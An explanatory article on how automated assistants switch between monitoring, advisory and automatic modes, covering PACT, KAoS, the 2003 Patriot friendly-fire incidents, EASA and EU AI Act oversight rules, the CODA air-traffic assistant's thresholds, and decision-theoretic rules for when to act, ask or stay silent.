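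Permission can also run out after a fixed time or when conditions change, and the designer has to decide what happens then. A pump that stopped after four hours could kill the patient, so it would be safer to hold the last rate and call a nurse. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), an opinion article about air taxis, asks whether a permission stays valid when the weather, the quality of the data or the behaviour of the software changes. In its example, a thunderstorm blocks an air taxi's route just as communications deteriorate and another aircraft enters the corridor. Rules written for each of these events alone may conflict, or not cover the situation, when all three happen together.

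### PACT: a contract for each task

From the late 1980s, researchers in aviation medicine worried about fighter pilots who blacked out in tight turns or lost their sense of which way was up. They considered a "safety net" that would fly the aircraft until the pilot recovered. Pilots were wary of a machine that could override them. The British Cognitive Cockpit project looked for a way to let the machine step in on terms that the pilot had already accepted, as described by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*. The result was PACT, short for pilot authorisation and control of tasks. It has six levels:

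| PACT level | What the computer does | What the pilot does | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Commanded | Nothing | Everything | None |
| 1, At Call | Advises if asked | Decides and acts | Advisory |
| 2, Advisory | Advises | Accepts the advice or not, and acts | Advisory |
| 3, In Support | Advises, and acts if authorised | Authorises the action | Advisory |
| 4, Direct Support | Announces an action and carries it out | Can revoke it | Automatic |
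| 5, Automatic | Acts | Can interrupt | Automatic |

A pilot can use standing defaults, choose levels while planning the mission, or change them in flight. The system can also change a level by itself, under rules the pilot has agreed to. For each task, the contract consists of a default level, the other levels allowed, and the circumstances that trigger a change.

Taylor and colleagues describe the contract for releasing chaff, a cloud of material that confuses enemy radar. The default is level 5, at which the computer releases chaff without asking. In certain circumstances, for example when less than 30% of the chaff remains, the level may drop to 4, 2 or 0, but never to 3 or 1. In their example mission, a missile radar detects the aircraft while chaff is short, and the task drops to level 4. The computer announces that it is about to release chaff, then does so when the time expires unless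 the pilot cancels. The pilot can therefore save the chaff for later, but he still gets protection if he is too busy to respond.

Later in the story, the aircraft is leaking fuel and the computer infers that the pilot is under stress. It raises its autonomy level for flares and electronic countermeasures from 3 to 4, because he may be too busy to authorise them. It lowers the level for missile-avoidance manoeuvres from 3 to 2, because fuel is short. An assistant with a single autonomy setting for all tasks could not do both. The pilot can see the new levels on a display, ask for the reason and override them.

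The evidence for PACT is a demonstration in which a test pilot repeatedly completed much of the scripted mission with the prototype. The team added the episode of disorientation as an illustration. The demonstration shows that pilots and engineers can write limits in this form, but not that pilots make fewer mistakes with them. A pilot under fire may forget what he agreed to in the briefing room, and the contract covers only the circumstances that somebody anticipated.

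### KAoS: limits that software can check

PACT suits a single pilot who knows every task on the list. A network of many programs, perhaps belonging to different organisations, needs limits that a computer can read. KAoS, a set of software services developed with funding from NASA and the American military research agency DARPA, stores limits in this form. Bradshaw, who later criticised autonomy levels, led the work.

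A KAoS policy permits or forbids a class of actions, or imposes or waives a duty. It specifies the actor, the kind of action, the circumstances, and the policy's priority. The categories come from an ontology, a formal dictionary that might define a circuit breaker as a kind of switch, so that a rule about switches also covers breakers. An administrator also chooses whether to allow or forbid all actions that no policy mentions.

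Suppose an assistant helps to run a power grid. Policy A, with priority 5, permits it to open circuit breakers in the northern district. Policy B, with priority 10, forbids any software to open a breaker that supplies a hospital. The two conflict over northern breakers that supply hospitals. KAoS finds such conflicts by logical inference, checking whether any action could fall under both policies. The policy with the higher priority wins, and KAoS cuts the overlap out of the other:

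A′ = A − (A ∩ B)

The assistant may now open northern breakers that don't supply a hospital. If B had covered everything in A, nothing of A would remain. When priorities are equal, precedence can depend on the time of the last update.

Duties can also conflict with prohibitions. If a third policy obliges the assistant to disconnect any overheating line, and one of those lines feeds a hospital, the policies' priority numbers determine whether the line burns or the hospital loses power. A person has to choose these numbers well, because the software only applies them consistently.

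Now a storm is coming, and a supervisor wants people to make every switching decision in the north until morning. She adds Policy D, with priority 10, which forbids software to open any northern breaker before six o'clock. KAoS checks the new policy against the others and sends the result to its guards, small programs between each assistant and the equipment. When the assistant tries to open a northern breaker, the guard blocks the attempt, so nobody has to rewrite the assistant or rely on it to follow the policy. At six, Policy D lapses and A′ applies again.

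The guards can enforce a policy only on actions that pass through them, and only if the categories are right. If the database lists a new hospital as an office block, the guard will let the assistant cut the hospital's power even though every part of the system is working as designed.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot, the American army's air-defence system, made a mistake of this kind with a missile. Its radar tracks objects and its computer classifies them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two settings for firing. In the semi-automatic setting, Patriot fires only if the operator authorises the shot, and in the automatic setting, it fires unless the operator stops it. These correspond to advisory and automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

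On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the track appeared to be coming straight at the battery. The system sent the standard electronic query asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and got no reply. The battery's crew then launched in self-defence. They had followed the rules of engagement, a conclusion US Central Command also reached, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

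The Ministry of Defence board found that the classification criteria were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and that they should have been much tighter given what was known about Iraq's weapons. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio.

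The battery's permission to fire could have lapsed, or at least narrowed, when it lost so many ways of recognising friendly forces. A battery cut off from headquarters may also be the one that most needs to defend itself, but the designers of the rules, unlike the crew, could have weighed that trade-off in advance.

The crew did have a decision to make, but accounts differ on how long they had. The Ministry of Defence says about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than ten seconds. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. But the army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

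After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted another check before any shot. They put the launchers on standby but, by Hawley's account, left the system in automatic mode, so it would fire as soon as a launcher became ready. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired and, with no ballistic missile to hit, its missile homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

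The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on Central Command's summary. Operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, each report made the other operators more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts may describe the same order, since Hawley agrees that bringing the launchers to ready amounted to an order to fire. But they suggest different fixes. If the officer meant to fire, he needed better information about the target. If he didn't, the fault lay in two safeguards that worked separately but failed together, and better information about the target would have come too late.

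The Defense Science Board (2005), reviewing Patriot's performance, described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and a poor match for the Iraq war, though it considered such a design necessary against heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Two of the eleven American Patriot engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. With a hundred times as many enemy missiles and the same two mistakes, the share would have been 0.2%, and people might have judged the same limits a success.

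After the second shooting, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the units' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its specific permission for each shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the new limit largely took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, but the case shows that a limit written after an accident can prevent a repeat at the expense of most of the system's usefulness.

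The later changes were more careful. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. The reviewer of the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its identification signal with a controller after take-off, and that cockpits warn of every type of identification failure. The US Army revised Patriot's software and tested a larger coordination centre at battalion level, so that two people in a van would no longer make the decision alone. Hawley reported in 2007 that friendly-fire errors were still far too frequent in that test. Ten years later, he credited the army with accepting that the system can be wrong and with teaching crews to question it. He still found the training too short, and in his view an automatic system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

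### Limits set by regulators

Civil operators cannot simply choose their own limits, because regulators restrict how much authority they may hand over. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by the authority that remains with the user:

| EASA level | What the AI does | User's authority | Nearest mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full | Monitoring |
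| 1B | Helps the user to decide | Full | Advisory |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the user's direction | Full | Advisory or automatic |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Automatic |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | Limited | Automatic |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | Outside the three modes |

Level 2A is hard to classify because "direction" can mean either approving each action or giving a general instruction beforehand. Knowing what happens when the user stays silent would settle which meaning applies.

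The distinction between levels 2A and 2B is the closest EASA comes to addressing switching. At 2A (cooperation), the user and the system follow a division of tasks fixed in advance. At 2B (collaboration), they can redistribute tasks while working, and EASA expects them to share an understanding of the situation. An assistant that changes its own mode as conditions change seems to belong at 2B, even if it only gives advice most of the time.

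In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data, but not yet level 3. They set general requirements for assurance and human factors, but do not specify a minimum veto window or the workload at which a task should pass between the human and the AI. Each applicant therefore has to choose and justify these values.

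Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, critical infrastructure and medicine. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

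The article does not generally require approval before the system acts, except for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. There, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows some exemptions. Other systems may run in automatic mode if oversight is effective. The article does not specify who may change the mode, what should trigger a change or how long the operator must have to object. The right to reverse an output also does not help when its effects are irreversible. The drug pump's maker would still have to work out what a safe state is for a patient who needs the drug.

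The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft and air traffic equipment. Instead, the Act requires future aviation rules to take its requirements into account, and EASA's specifications are meant to do that.

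The Act excludes military systems, but Patriot shows why the word "effectively" matters. Its operators could refuse to fire in one mode and stop the engagement in the other, and in both they could abort a missile in flight. A regulator who checked only for override and stop controls would have found them. The World Economic Forum article proposes a stricter test: the person in charge must have the information, competence, time and technical means to influence the outcome. The battery that shot down the Tornado had the controls, but it lacked identification codes and a direct link to headquarters, and its crew had at most about a minute to decide.

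## Switching by thresholds, worked through for an air traffic control assistant

Operating limits define what an assistant may do in each mode, and a trigger switches it from one mode to another. The trigger is an event or measured value that the designers choose beforehand. The simplest kind is a threshold. For example, the assistant might begin to offer help when fifteen aircraft are in the sector. The hard parts are choosing what to measure and keeping the assistant from switching back and forth when the value hovers around the threshold.

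### What can start a switch

Some triggers are outside events, such as an engine failure, a closed runway or, in PACT, a shortage of chaff. Others depend on task load, such as the number of aircraft in a sector or of calls waiting for an answer. Designers can also measure the operator's physiology or performance. Slow responses and missed signals, for example, suggest that the operator has too much to do. Elapsed time can also be a trigger, as when an assistant hands a task back after twenty minutes to keep the operator in practice.

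*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) describes the trade-off between scheduling switches in advance and triggering them by measuring the operator. Designers can study operators beforehand, find the points in a mission where performance usually suffers, and schedule the switches there. The operator then knows when to expect them. But a schedule is of little use in an emergency, when the operator may need help most. A system that measures the operator continuously can respond to unexpected events and adjust to the individual. However, it needs more computation and may switch back and forth so rapidly that the operator loses track of which mode is on.

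Montgomery tested performance as a trigger in two experiments for NASA. In the first, 17 students ran a simulated plant. They had to keep two reservoirs between 25 and 75 units, click on a bar whenever it turned red, and reset any of four gauges that rose above 75. The computer could take over the gauges. The students controlled the reservoirs about equally well whether they or the computer decided when to switch. The best overall results came when the computer took over the gauges based on performance in both the main and the secondary task, and the students chose when to take them back. But those results depended on leaving the gauges automated much of the time.

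The second experiment compared two criteria for switching. One was a fixed performance threshold, and the other also required evidence that performance was continuing to change beyond it. The stricter criterion improved performance with less use of automation. Participants also made fewer responses that belonged to the wrong mode, though they did slightly worse on the secondary task. They were students running an invented plant, but the result supports waiting for a sustained change before switching.

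### Measuring the operator's body

Performance can be a late sign of strain, because an operator may keep doing the main task well by putting in more effort until there is none left to add. Physiological measurements might reveal the strain earlier. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (EEG), and other sensors track the heart, the eyes or the skin's conductance. In a closed loop, software estimates workload or fatigue from these signals, uses the estimate to set the mode, and keeps measuring while the operator works in the new mode.

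NASA was already developing a closed loop of this kind when Montgomery wrote, using EEG to set the level of automation that would keep a crew engaged. In air traffic control, Aricò and colleagues used an EEG workload index to trigger automation in 2016, and Di Flumeri and colleagues used brain signals in 2019 to try to keep controllers mentally involved in highly automated work. CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant) is a European research project that builds on both trials. It is for controllers who handle aircraft en route between airports.

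In March 2025, the CODA team tested its sensors and software with four controllers in a real-time simulation. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports that EEG reliably assessed the controllers' current workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance. Predicting these states, which an assistant must do to step in before a peak, was harder. Forecasts of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and barely changed over time.

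There are wider reasons for caution, several of which the project's designers acknowledge. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* that many things besides mental state affect heart and brain signals. Studies disagree about the effects of some mental states, and some effects appear only after a delay. People also differ, so a single threshold would be wrong for many of them. For example, a heart rate of 80 beats a minute is high for a controller who rests at 55 but ordinary for one who rests at 75.

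Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms if overload is rare. Suppose a controller is overloaded 5% of the time, and the detector classifies both overloaded and normal moments correctly 90% of the time. In 1,000 readings, it reports overload correctly 45 times and wrongly 95 times, so about two in three of its reports are false. Waiting for several matching readings in a row removes many errors caused by brief noise, such as a clenched jaw disturbing the electrodes, but it doesn't help if the software always mistakes a controller's normal state for strain.

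### CODA's modes and the tasks it may take

CODA has three modes, which match the three general ones closely:

| CODA's name | What the assistant does | If the controller does nothing | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | The task stays with the controller | Monitoring |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking over a task and waits for confirmation | The task stays with the controller | Advisory |
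| Proactive-Strong | Starts to take over a task, notifies the controller and allows a short veto window | The task passes to CODA | Automatic |

Veyrié and colleagues chose three as a compromise, few enough for controllers to keep track of but enough to separate recommending from acting.

The modes determine who starts a transfer of work. Even in Manual mode, a controller can assign a task to CODA. In the paper, "taking over" a task means only that it moves to CODA's side of the screen, with a notice, a reason and a way to take it back. CODA gains no authority to issue instructions that keep aircraft apart or to talk freely to pilots.

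A task must meet five conditions before CODA may take it:

1. It does not directly create, change or replace a clearance (an instruction or permission given to a pilot) that concerns separation or safety.
2. It has no direct and immediate effect on the minimum distances between aircraft.
3. It has limited duration and consequences.
4. The controller can see it, interrupt it, reverse it and recover from it.
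5. Nothing in the local traffic, coordination or radio communication makes it unclear whether delegation is appropriate.

CODA can take over tasks such as changing the code by which radar identifies an aircraft, preparing a standard arrival route, providing routine weather information and preparing to hand a flight to the next sector. The controller always keeps the task of detecting and resolving conflicts, in which two aircraft may come too close. CODA may not take over any task for a flight in a suspected conflict.

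The same instruction can pass or fail the fifth condition depending on its purpose. CODA may help with a speed change that smooths the flow of traffic, but not with one that keeps two aircraft apart. However, the controller may be the only one who knows the purpose. Veyrié and colleagues give the example of a controller who deliberately delays an instruction to keep several landing sequences open. The software can misclassify this as a routine task that nobody has done yet. To handle such cases, they let the controller reject, veto or reclaim the task. That is reasonable, but it leaves the controller partly responsible for checking the fifth condition at the busy moments when CODA is most likely to step in.

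### From three indices to one score

CODA chooses its mode using three indices. Traffic (T) covers the number and density of aircraft and the complexity of their paths. Task load (L) covers pending and expected routine work, such as radio contacts and handovers between sectors. Mental state (M) summarises the estimates of workload, stress, fatigue, vigilance and drowsiness. A high M means the controller has little spare capacity, although the paper also calls this index "readiness", which suggests the opposite.

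The software rates each index low, medium or high, which it counts as 1, 2 or 3. It does so once for the present and once for a short time ahead. For any index X, the score is

S_X = w_c X_c + w_p X_p

where X_c is the current value, X_p the predicted value, and the weights w_c and w_p are not negative and add up to 1. A larger w_p makes the assistant anticipate more, at the risk of reacting to peaks that never come. The highest of the three scores then determines the mode:

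S = max(S_T, S_L, S_M)

The paper gives no values for the weights or thresholds. The thresholds in this table are illustrative:

| Change of mode | Score needed | Mental-state estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring to advisory | 1.8 or more | Not required |
| Advisory to automatic | 2.5 or more | Must be available and reliable |
| Automatic to advisory | 2.1 or less | Losing it also causes this change |
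| Advisory to monitoring | 1.4 or less | Losing it also causes this change |

Hysteresis and dwell time keep the assistant from switching rapidly back and forth between modes. Hysteresis means that the threshold for switching up is higher than the one for switching back. Here, the assistant enters automatic mode when the score reaches 2.5 and stays there until the score falls to 2.1. Dwell time is the minimum time a condition must hold before the mode changes. CODA's dwell time for switching down is at least as long as the one for switching up, so the assistant does not withdraw help at the first lull.

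The mental-state estimate also has a confidence value, c_M, and CODA may enter automatic mode only if c_M is at least c_min. If the estimate is missing or c_M is below c_min, the software ignores M and uses the higher of S_T and S_L.

### A worked example

This example uses illustrative weights of 0.6 for the present and 0.4 for the prediction. Task load and mental state stay low, the mental-state estimate is reliable, and each situation lasts longer than the dwell time.

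| Traffic now and predicted | Score | Resulting mode |
|---|---|---|
| Low, low (1, 1) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0 | Monitoring |
| Medium, high (2, 3) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 | Advisory |
| High, high (3, 3) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.0 | Automatic |
| Medium, medium (2, 2) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.0 | Advisory |

At 2.4 the score has passed 1.8 but not 2.5, so CODA recommends and waits. At 3.0 CODA starts to take eligible tasks unless the controller objects. When the score drops to 2.0, below the 2.1 threshold, CODA goes back to recommending. It does not return to monitoring, because that requires a score of 1.4.

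Suppose traffic alternates between "medium now, high soon" and "high now, medium soon", so that the score alternates between 2.4 and 2.6. With a single threshold at 2.5 and no dwell time, the mode would flip at every change. With hysteresis, CODA moves into automatic mode if the score stays at 2.6 for longer than the dwell time, and it remains there because 2.4 is still above the 2.1 threshold for switching back. If the score never stays at 2.6 that long, CODA remains in advisory mode. Either way, the controller sees at most one mode change.

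Hysteresis does not always work well, because the indices are coarse. Suppose the prediction is steady at medium while the current number of aircraft hovers at the boundary between medium and high. One aircraft more or less moves the score between 2.0 and 2.6, which crosses both the downward threshold of 2.1 and the upward threshold of 2.5, so only the dwell times slow the switching. A designer could prevent this by widening the gap between the thresholds, or by applying hysteresis to the indices, so that traffic becomes "high" at sixteen aircraft but returns to "medium" only at thirteen.

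The weights also limit how much a forecast can affect the assistant's mode. A quiet sector with a busy forecast (1, 3) scores 1.8, just enough for advisory mode. A forecast cannot trigger automatic mode unless current traffic is already high, since (2, 3) scores only 2.4. That restriction may be sensible, but it follows from the choice of 0.6 and 0.4, and a designer who chose those weights for another reason might not notice it.

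### Faults in the published rule

Because S is the maximum of three scores, one high index is enough to raise the mode. In the worked example, heavy traffic alone put CODA into automatic mode while the controller's mental state showed no strain. Elsewhere in the paper, Veyrié and colleagues write that a high M can support a higher mode when traffic, task load or both also indicate demand. In their own example, all three are high before the assistant may enter automatic mode. The published rule, however, requires only a reliable estimate of M, whatever its value.

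The difference matters most at night, when a drowsy controller may have two aircraft and nothing pending. T and L both score 1.0 and M scores 3.0. CODA uses the maximum, so it switches to automatic mode, where it can take away some of the little work that was keeping the controller awake. A bored person may need more to do. Montgomery cites a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which people monitored an engine alongside other flight tasks. Participants detected more faults when the system briefly returned the engine task to them than when it kept the task automated throughout.

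Taking the maximum is easier to defend for the move into advisory mode, because an unnecessary recommendation distracts the controller only briefly, while a missed overload could do much more harm. For automatic mode, the text seems a better guide than the formula, and the smallest fix would be to require high traffic or task load before a high M can trigger the switch. Requiring strain as well would stop CODA from taking work away from a controller who is coping, but it would also delay help until the sensors detected or predicted trouble.

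The rule also handles missing mental-state data inconsistently, which is a worse fault. In the text, Veyrié and colleagues offer two policies for when the estimate is missing or unreliable. CODA can continue on traffic and task load alone, going no higher than advisory mode, or it can stay in monitoring mode. Either policy would work, but their list of transitions takes the move up from the first and the move down from the second. A high traffic score moves CODA from monitoring to advisory mode without any mental-state estimate, and the lack of an estimate then sends it back.

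Read literally, this produces the cycling that hysteresis and dwell time are meant to prevent. With traffic at 3.0 and a dead sensor, CODA would wait for the dwell time, enter advisory mode, drop out at once, and start again. The list refers to an estimate that "becomes" unavailable, so perhaps only the moment of loss counts. The cycling would then stop, but a controller at the peak of traffic would still lose the assistant's recommendations when an electrode slipped, until the dwell time had passed. Deleting the mental-state condition from the change between advisory and monitoring mode would solve both problems under the first policy.

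The confidence test needs its own safeguard against brief dips, since it has neither hysteresis nor a dwell time for leaving automatic mode. If c_M hovers around its minimum, each drop below it ends automatic mode immediately.

Designers can search for such faults before anyone uses the system. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) build a simplified model of a simulated driver and compute whether the automation can keep the car safe whatever the modelled driver does. CODA's transition list is short enough that it could be checked much more simply, by going through every mode with the sensor on and off.

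The policy covers 3⁶ = 729 combinations, because each of the three indices has three possible values now and three in the near future. That is too many to review one by one, so Veyrié and colleagues use a decision tree to reduce them to a few if-then rules for when to increase automation, decrease it or leave it alone. They limit the tree's depth, for example to four successive questions, which gives at most 16 rules that a reviewer can read in a few minutes.

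The tree can also supply reasons to show the controller, such as that traffic is high or soon will be. But the thresholds choose the mode while the system runs, and the tree is a separate model. If they disagree about a situation, the controller could read a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the switch. It would be safer to take the reason directly from the index that crossed the threshold, which the team also proposes to log.

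To check the policy against human judgement, the team collected 215 opinions from project partners, students and experienced controllers on which combinations should bring more or less automation. Even if each opinion concerned a different combination, they would cover less than 30% of the 729. Veyrié and colleagues treat them as preliminary material for adjusting thresholds, and they can support little more than that.

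### What the controller sees

The display has one column for the controller's tasks and one for CODA's, beside a vertical timeline. Each flight is a card that moves from one column to the other when responsibility changes. A task that CODA has proposed to take but the controller has not yet approved sits between the columns. Orange marks incoming flights that will soon need attention, and horizontal blue lines mark the times by which someone must review or carry out a task. A small triangle shows the current and predicted levels of traffic, task load and mental state, so the controller can see which determines the mode.

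When CODA proposes or makes a change, the display is meant to show what changed, which flight or task it affects, why it is happening now, what happens next, and what the controller can do about it. This includes what will happen if the controller takes no action, which is also what separates advisory from automatic mode. The designers put this information beside the task, with a countdown if one is running. A short notice appears automatically, and the controller can open a fuller explanation if there is time to read it.

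If the controller vetoes or reclaims a task before CODA begins to carry it out, the card moves back and the action stops. After that point, reclaiming the task returns responsibility to the controller but does not undo anything, so the controller corrects the result through normal procedures.

### What controllers asked for

The design was developed in three workshops at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse, between November 2023 and October 2024. Eight controllers took part, all instructors with more than 15 years' experience, along with three student controllers and two engineering students. The first workshop began with the controllers' current work and its difficulties, and covered both where help might be useful and when it would be unwelcome. This was a sensible way to keep participants from approving automation just because it was the topic of the meeting.

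The participants liked the idea of handing over routine tasks, but some features had to change. Controllers at the last workshop called the prototype's five-second veto window much too short, and thought ten seconds better and fifteen better still. Their complaint is plausible, because a controller in the middle of an eight-second radio call could miss a five-second window. The controllers also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before CODA had started on it.

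A drawback of longer windows is that more countdowns run at once. If CODA announced a task every ten seconds, a five-second window would leave one countdown running half the time. With a fifteen-second window, at least one would always be running, and often two. The team concluded that the window should be longer or adjustable, and that controllers should be able to reclaim a task until its execution starts.

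Controllers also wanted advance notice of mode changes, because a change affects how they plan traffic. They asked for the timeline to show modes in colour for five or six minutes into the past and the future. One said that a view of only three minutes was becoming uncomfortable. The threshold rule cannot always give five or six minutes' notice. Flight plans may show a busy period several minutes ahead, but a sudden rise in the current traffic or mental-state index can change the mode as soon as the dwell time has passed. A designer could show the expected mode as a forecast, but would have to make clear that it might change.

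The controllers had little interest in continuous reports on their own mental state. They thought the single word "FATIGUE" would be enough of a warning, with details available on request. They suggested alerting a supervisor when a controller was overloaded or tired. They also wanted CODA's information on the radar screen, with a symbol next to any value it had changed. The prototype used a separate display for technical reasons, and Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge that this may divide attention. However, showing everything on the radar screen could make it hard to tell the assistant's suggestions from established information.

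The discussion also made it less clear which tasks were routine. Controllers sorted the tasks into critical, non-critical and unsure, with exceptions that depended on the situation, such as how many aircraft were in a holding pattern. They did not want an assistant they had to keep checking, and they wanted to use it in moderation to avoid losing their skills. Several of these requests, including the longer veto window, come from the final workshop, which only two controllers attended. The requests are good reasons to change a prototype, but weak evidence of what European controllers in general would accept.

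### The simulation in Madrid

Veyrié and colleagues describe a design and say they have not measured its effect on workload, situation awareness or safety. The project's separate test was the March 2025 simulation in Madrid, in which the four controllers handled a gradual rise in traffic, a gradual fall, and a pattern with two sharp peaks. People playing pilots talked to the controllers by radio, and a yellow circle marked each flight that the AI was managing.

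The prototype was simpler than the published design. For technical reasons, it allocated whole flights rather than individual tasks, and it had only two levels of autonomy, advisory and automatic. The trial therefore did not test the full set of task rules.

Bonelli reports lower stress and fatigue, with better vigilance and situation awareness. Conflicts fell during peak traffic, and efficiency improved slightly. Neither the number of aircraft handled nor cost efficiency rose measurably. Mental workload, which CODA was meant to keep under control, did not change significantly. CODA's notice about its validation report lists workload among the improvements, but Bonelli's results do not support that claim.

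With only four controllers, the test could easily have missed a real reduction in workload, and its favourable results are uncertain for the same reason. Bonelli attributes the lack of change to the controllers still learning the system and having to monitor the flights that the AI was managing. Training should reduce the first problem, but the second may be part of the design, since a controller who might have to take back a flight has to keep following it.

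Veyrié and colleagues want future trials to compare CODA with an assistant that stays in one mode. These trials should also include a version that switches modes based on traffic and task load alone. CODA already measures both without attaching anything to the controller, and nobody has yet shown that adding the mental-state index improves the switching.

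## Choosing between acting, asking and staying silent

CODA selects a mode by comparing a score for how busy the controller is with thresholds, and that mode applies to every eligible task until the score changes. The mode does not depend on whether the controller wants a particular task done, or on how much harm a mistake would do. An assistant can also choose separately for each task, within its operating limits, by comparing the expected value of acting, asking and staying silent. These options correspond to automatic, advisory and monitoring behaviour.

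### Two thresholds from one probability

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) applied this calculation to LookOut, a Microsoft assistant that ran while people read their email. If a message seemed to propose a meeting, LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. A text classifier estimated the probability that the user wanted help with scheduling. Its first training set had about 500 messages that called for a calendar and 500 that didn't.

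Let p be that probability. Each option has one value if the user wants the action and another if not, and its expected value is the average of the two, weighted by p. These values are illustrative:

| Option | Value if wanted | Value if unwanted | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −20 | 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20 |
| Ask | +7 | −2 | 7p − 2(1 − p) = 9p − 2 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

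Asking makes the user stop and reply, so it is worth less than acting when the user wants the action, but it does much less damage when they don't, because they can say no.

Asking is better than staying silent when 9p − 2 is above 0, or when p is above 2/9 (about 0.22). Acting is better than asking when 30p − 20 is above 9p − 2, or when p is above 18/21 (about 0.86). The assistant should therefore stay silent below 0.22, ask between 0.22 and 0.86, and act above 0.86. If it had no way to ask, it should act whenever p was above 0.67, because acting would then be better than staying silent.

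The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Silence does more harm when the user is in a hurry. If silence lost 10 points whenever the user wanted the action, asking would be better than staying silent from p = 0.11 upward.

If the user is busy enough that any question carries an extra penalty of 3 points, and the other values stay the same, asking is best only between 0.56 and 0.71. If the extra penalty is more than 4 points, asking is never best, and the assistant should act above 0.67 and otherwise leave the user alone.

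A designer can also reduce the harm done by wrong guesses, which lowers the confidence the system needs before acting. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz found that people spent longer on long messages before they wanted help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer to offer help when a message was long.

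### How long to wait for an answer

If LookOut asked a question and got no reply, it waited for a time that depended on p, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. This does little harm if the user can still schedule the appointment later, but more if six colleagues are waiting in a meeting room to hear whether the user is coming.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, also considered the harm caused by delay. Their assistant plans a sequence of steps, called a transfer-of-control strategy. At each step, it gives the decision to a person, takes it back, or gains time by changing an arrangement with others, such as the start time of a meeting. A simple strategy is to ask the user, wait five minutes, and then act.

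Under the silence test, a system that asks the operator and waits indefinitely for an answer is in advisory mode. If it waits and then acts without an answer, it is in automatic mode, and the wait is the veto window.

To find the best waiting time, let f(t) be the probability density of a reply at time t, and F(t) the probability that a reply has come by then. W(t) is the cost of leaving the decision unmade until t. Uₕ is the value of the person's decision and Uₐ the value of the assistant's. If the assistant acts at time T, the expected value is

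V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t)[Uₕ − W(t)] dt + [1 − F(T)][Uₐ − W(T)]

The first term covers replies that come before T, and the second covers the case where none does. Differentiating with respect to T gives

V′(T) = f(T)(Uₕ − Uₐ) − [1 − F(T)]W′(T)

Setting this to zero and dividing by 1 − F(T) gives the condition for the best waiting time:

h(T)(Uₕ − Uₐ) = W′(T), where h = f/(1 − F)

Here h is the hazard rate, the chance per second that a reply arrives now if it has not arrived already. The left side is the expected gain from waiting another second, and the right side is the loss from that delay. Waiting makes sense until the two are equal.

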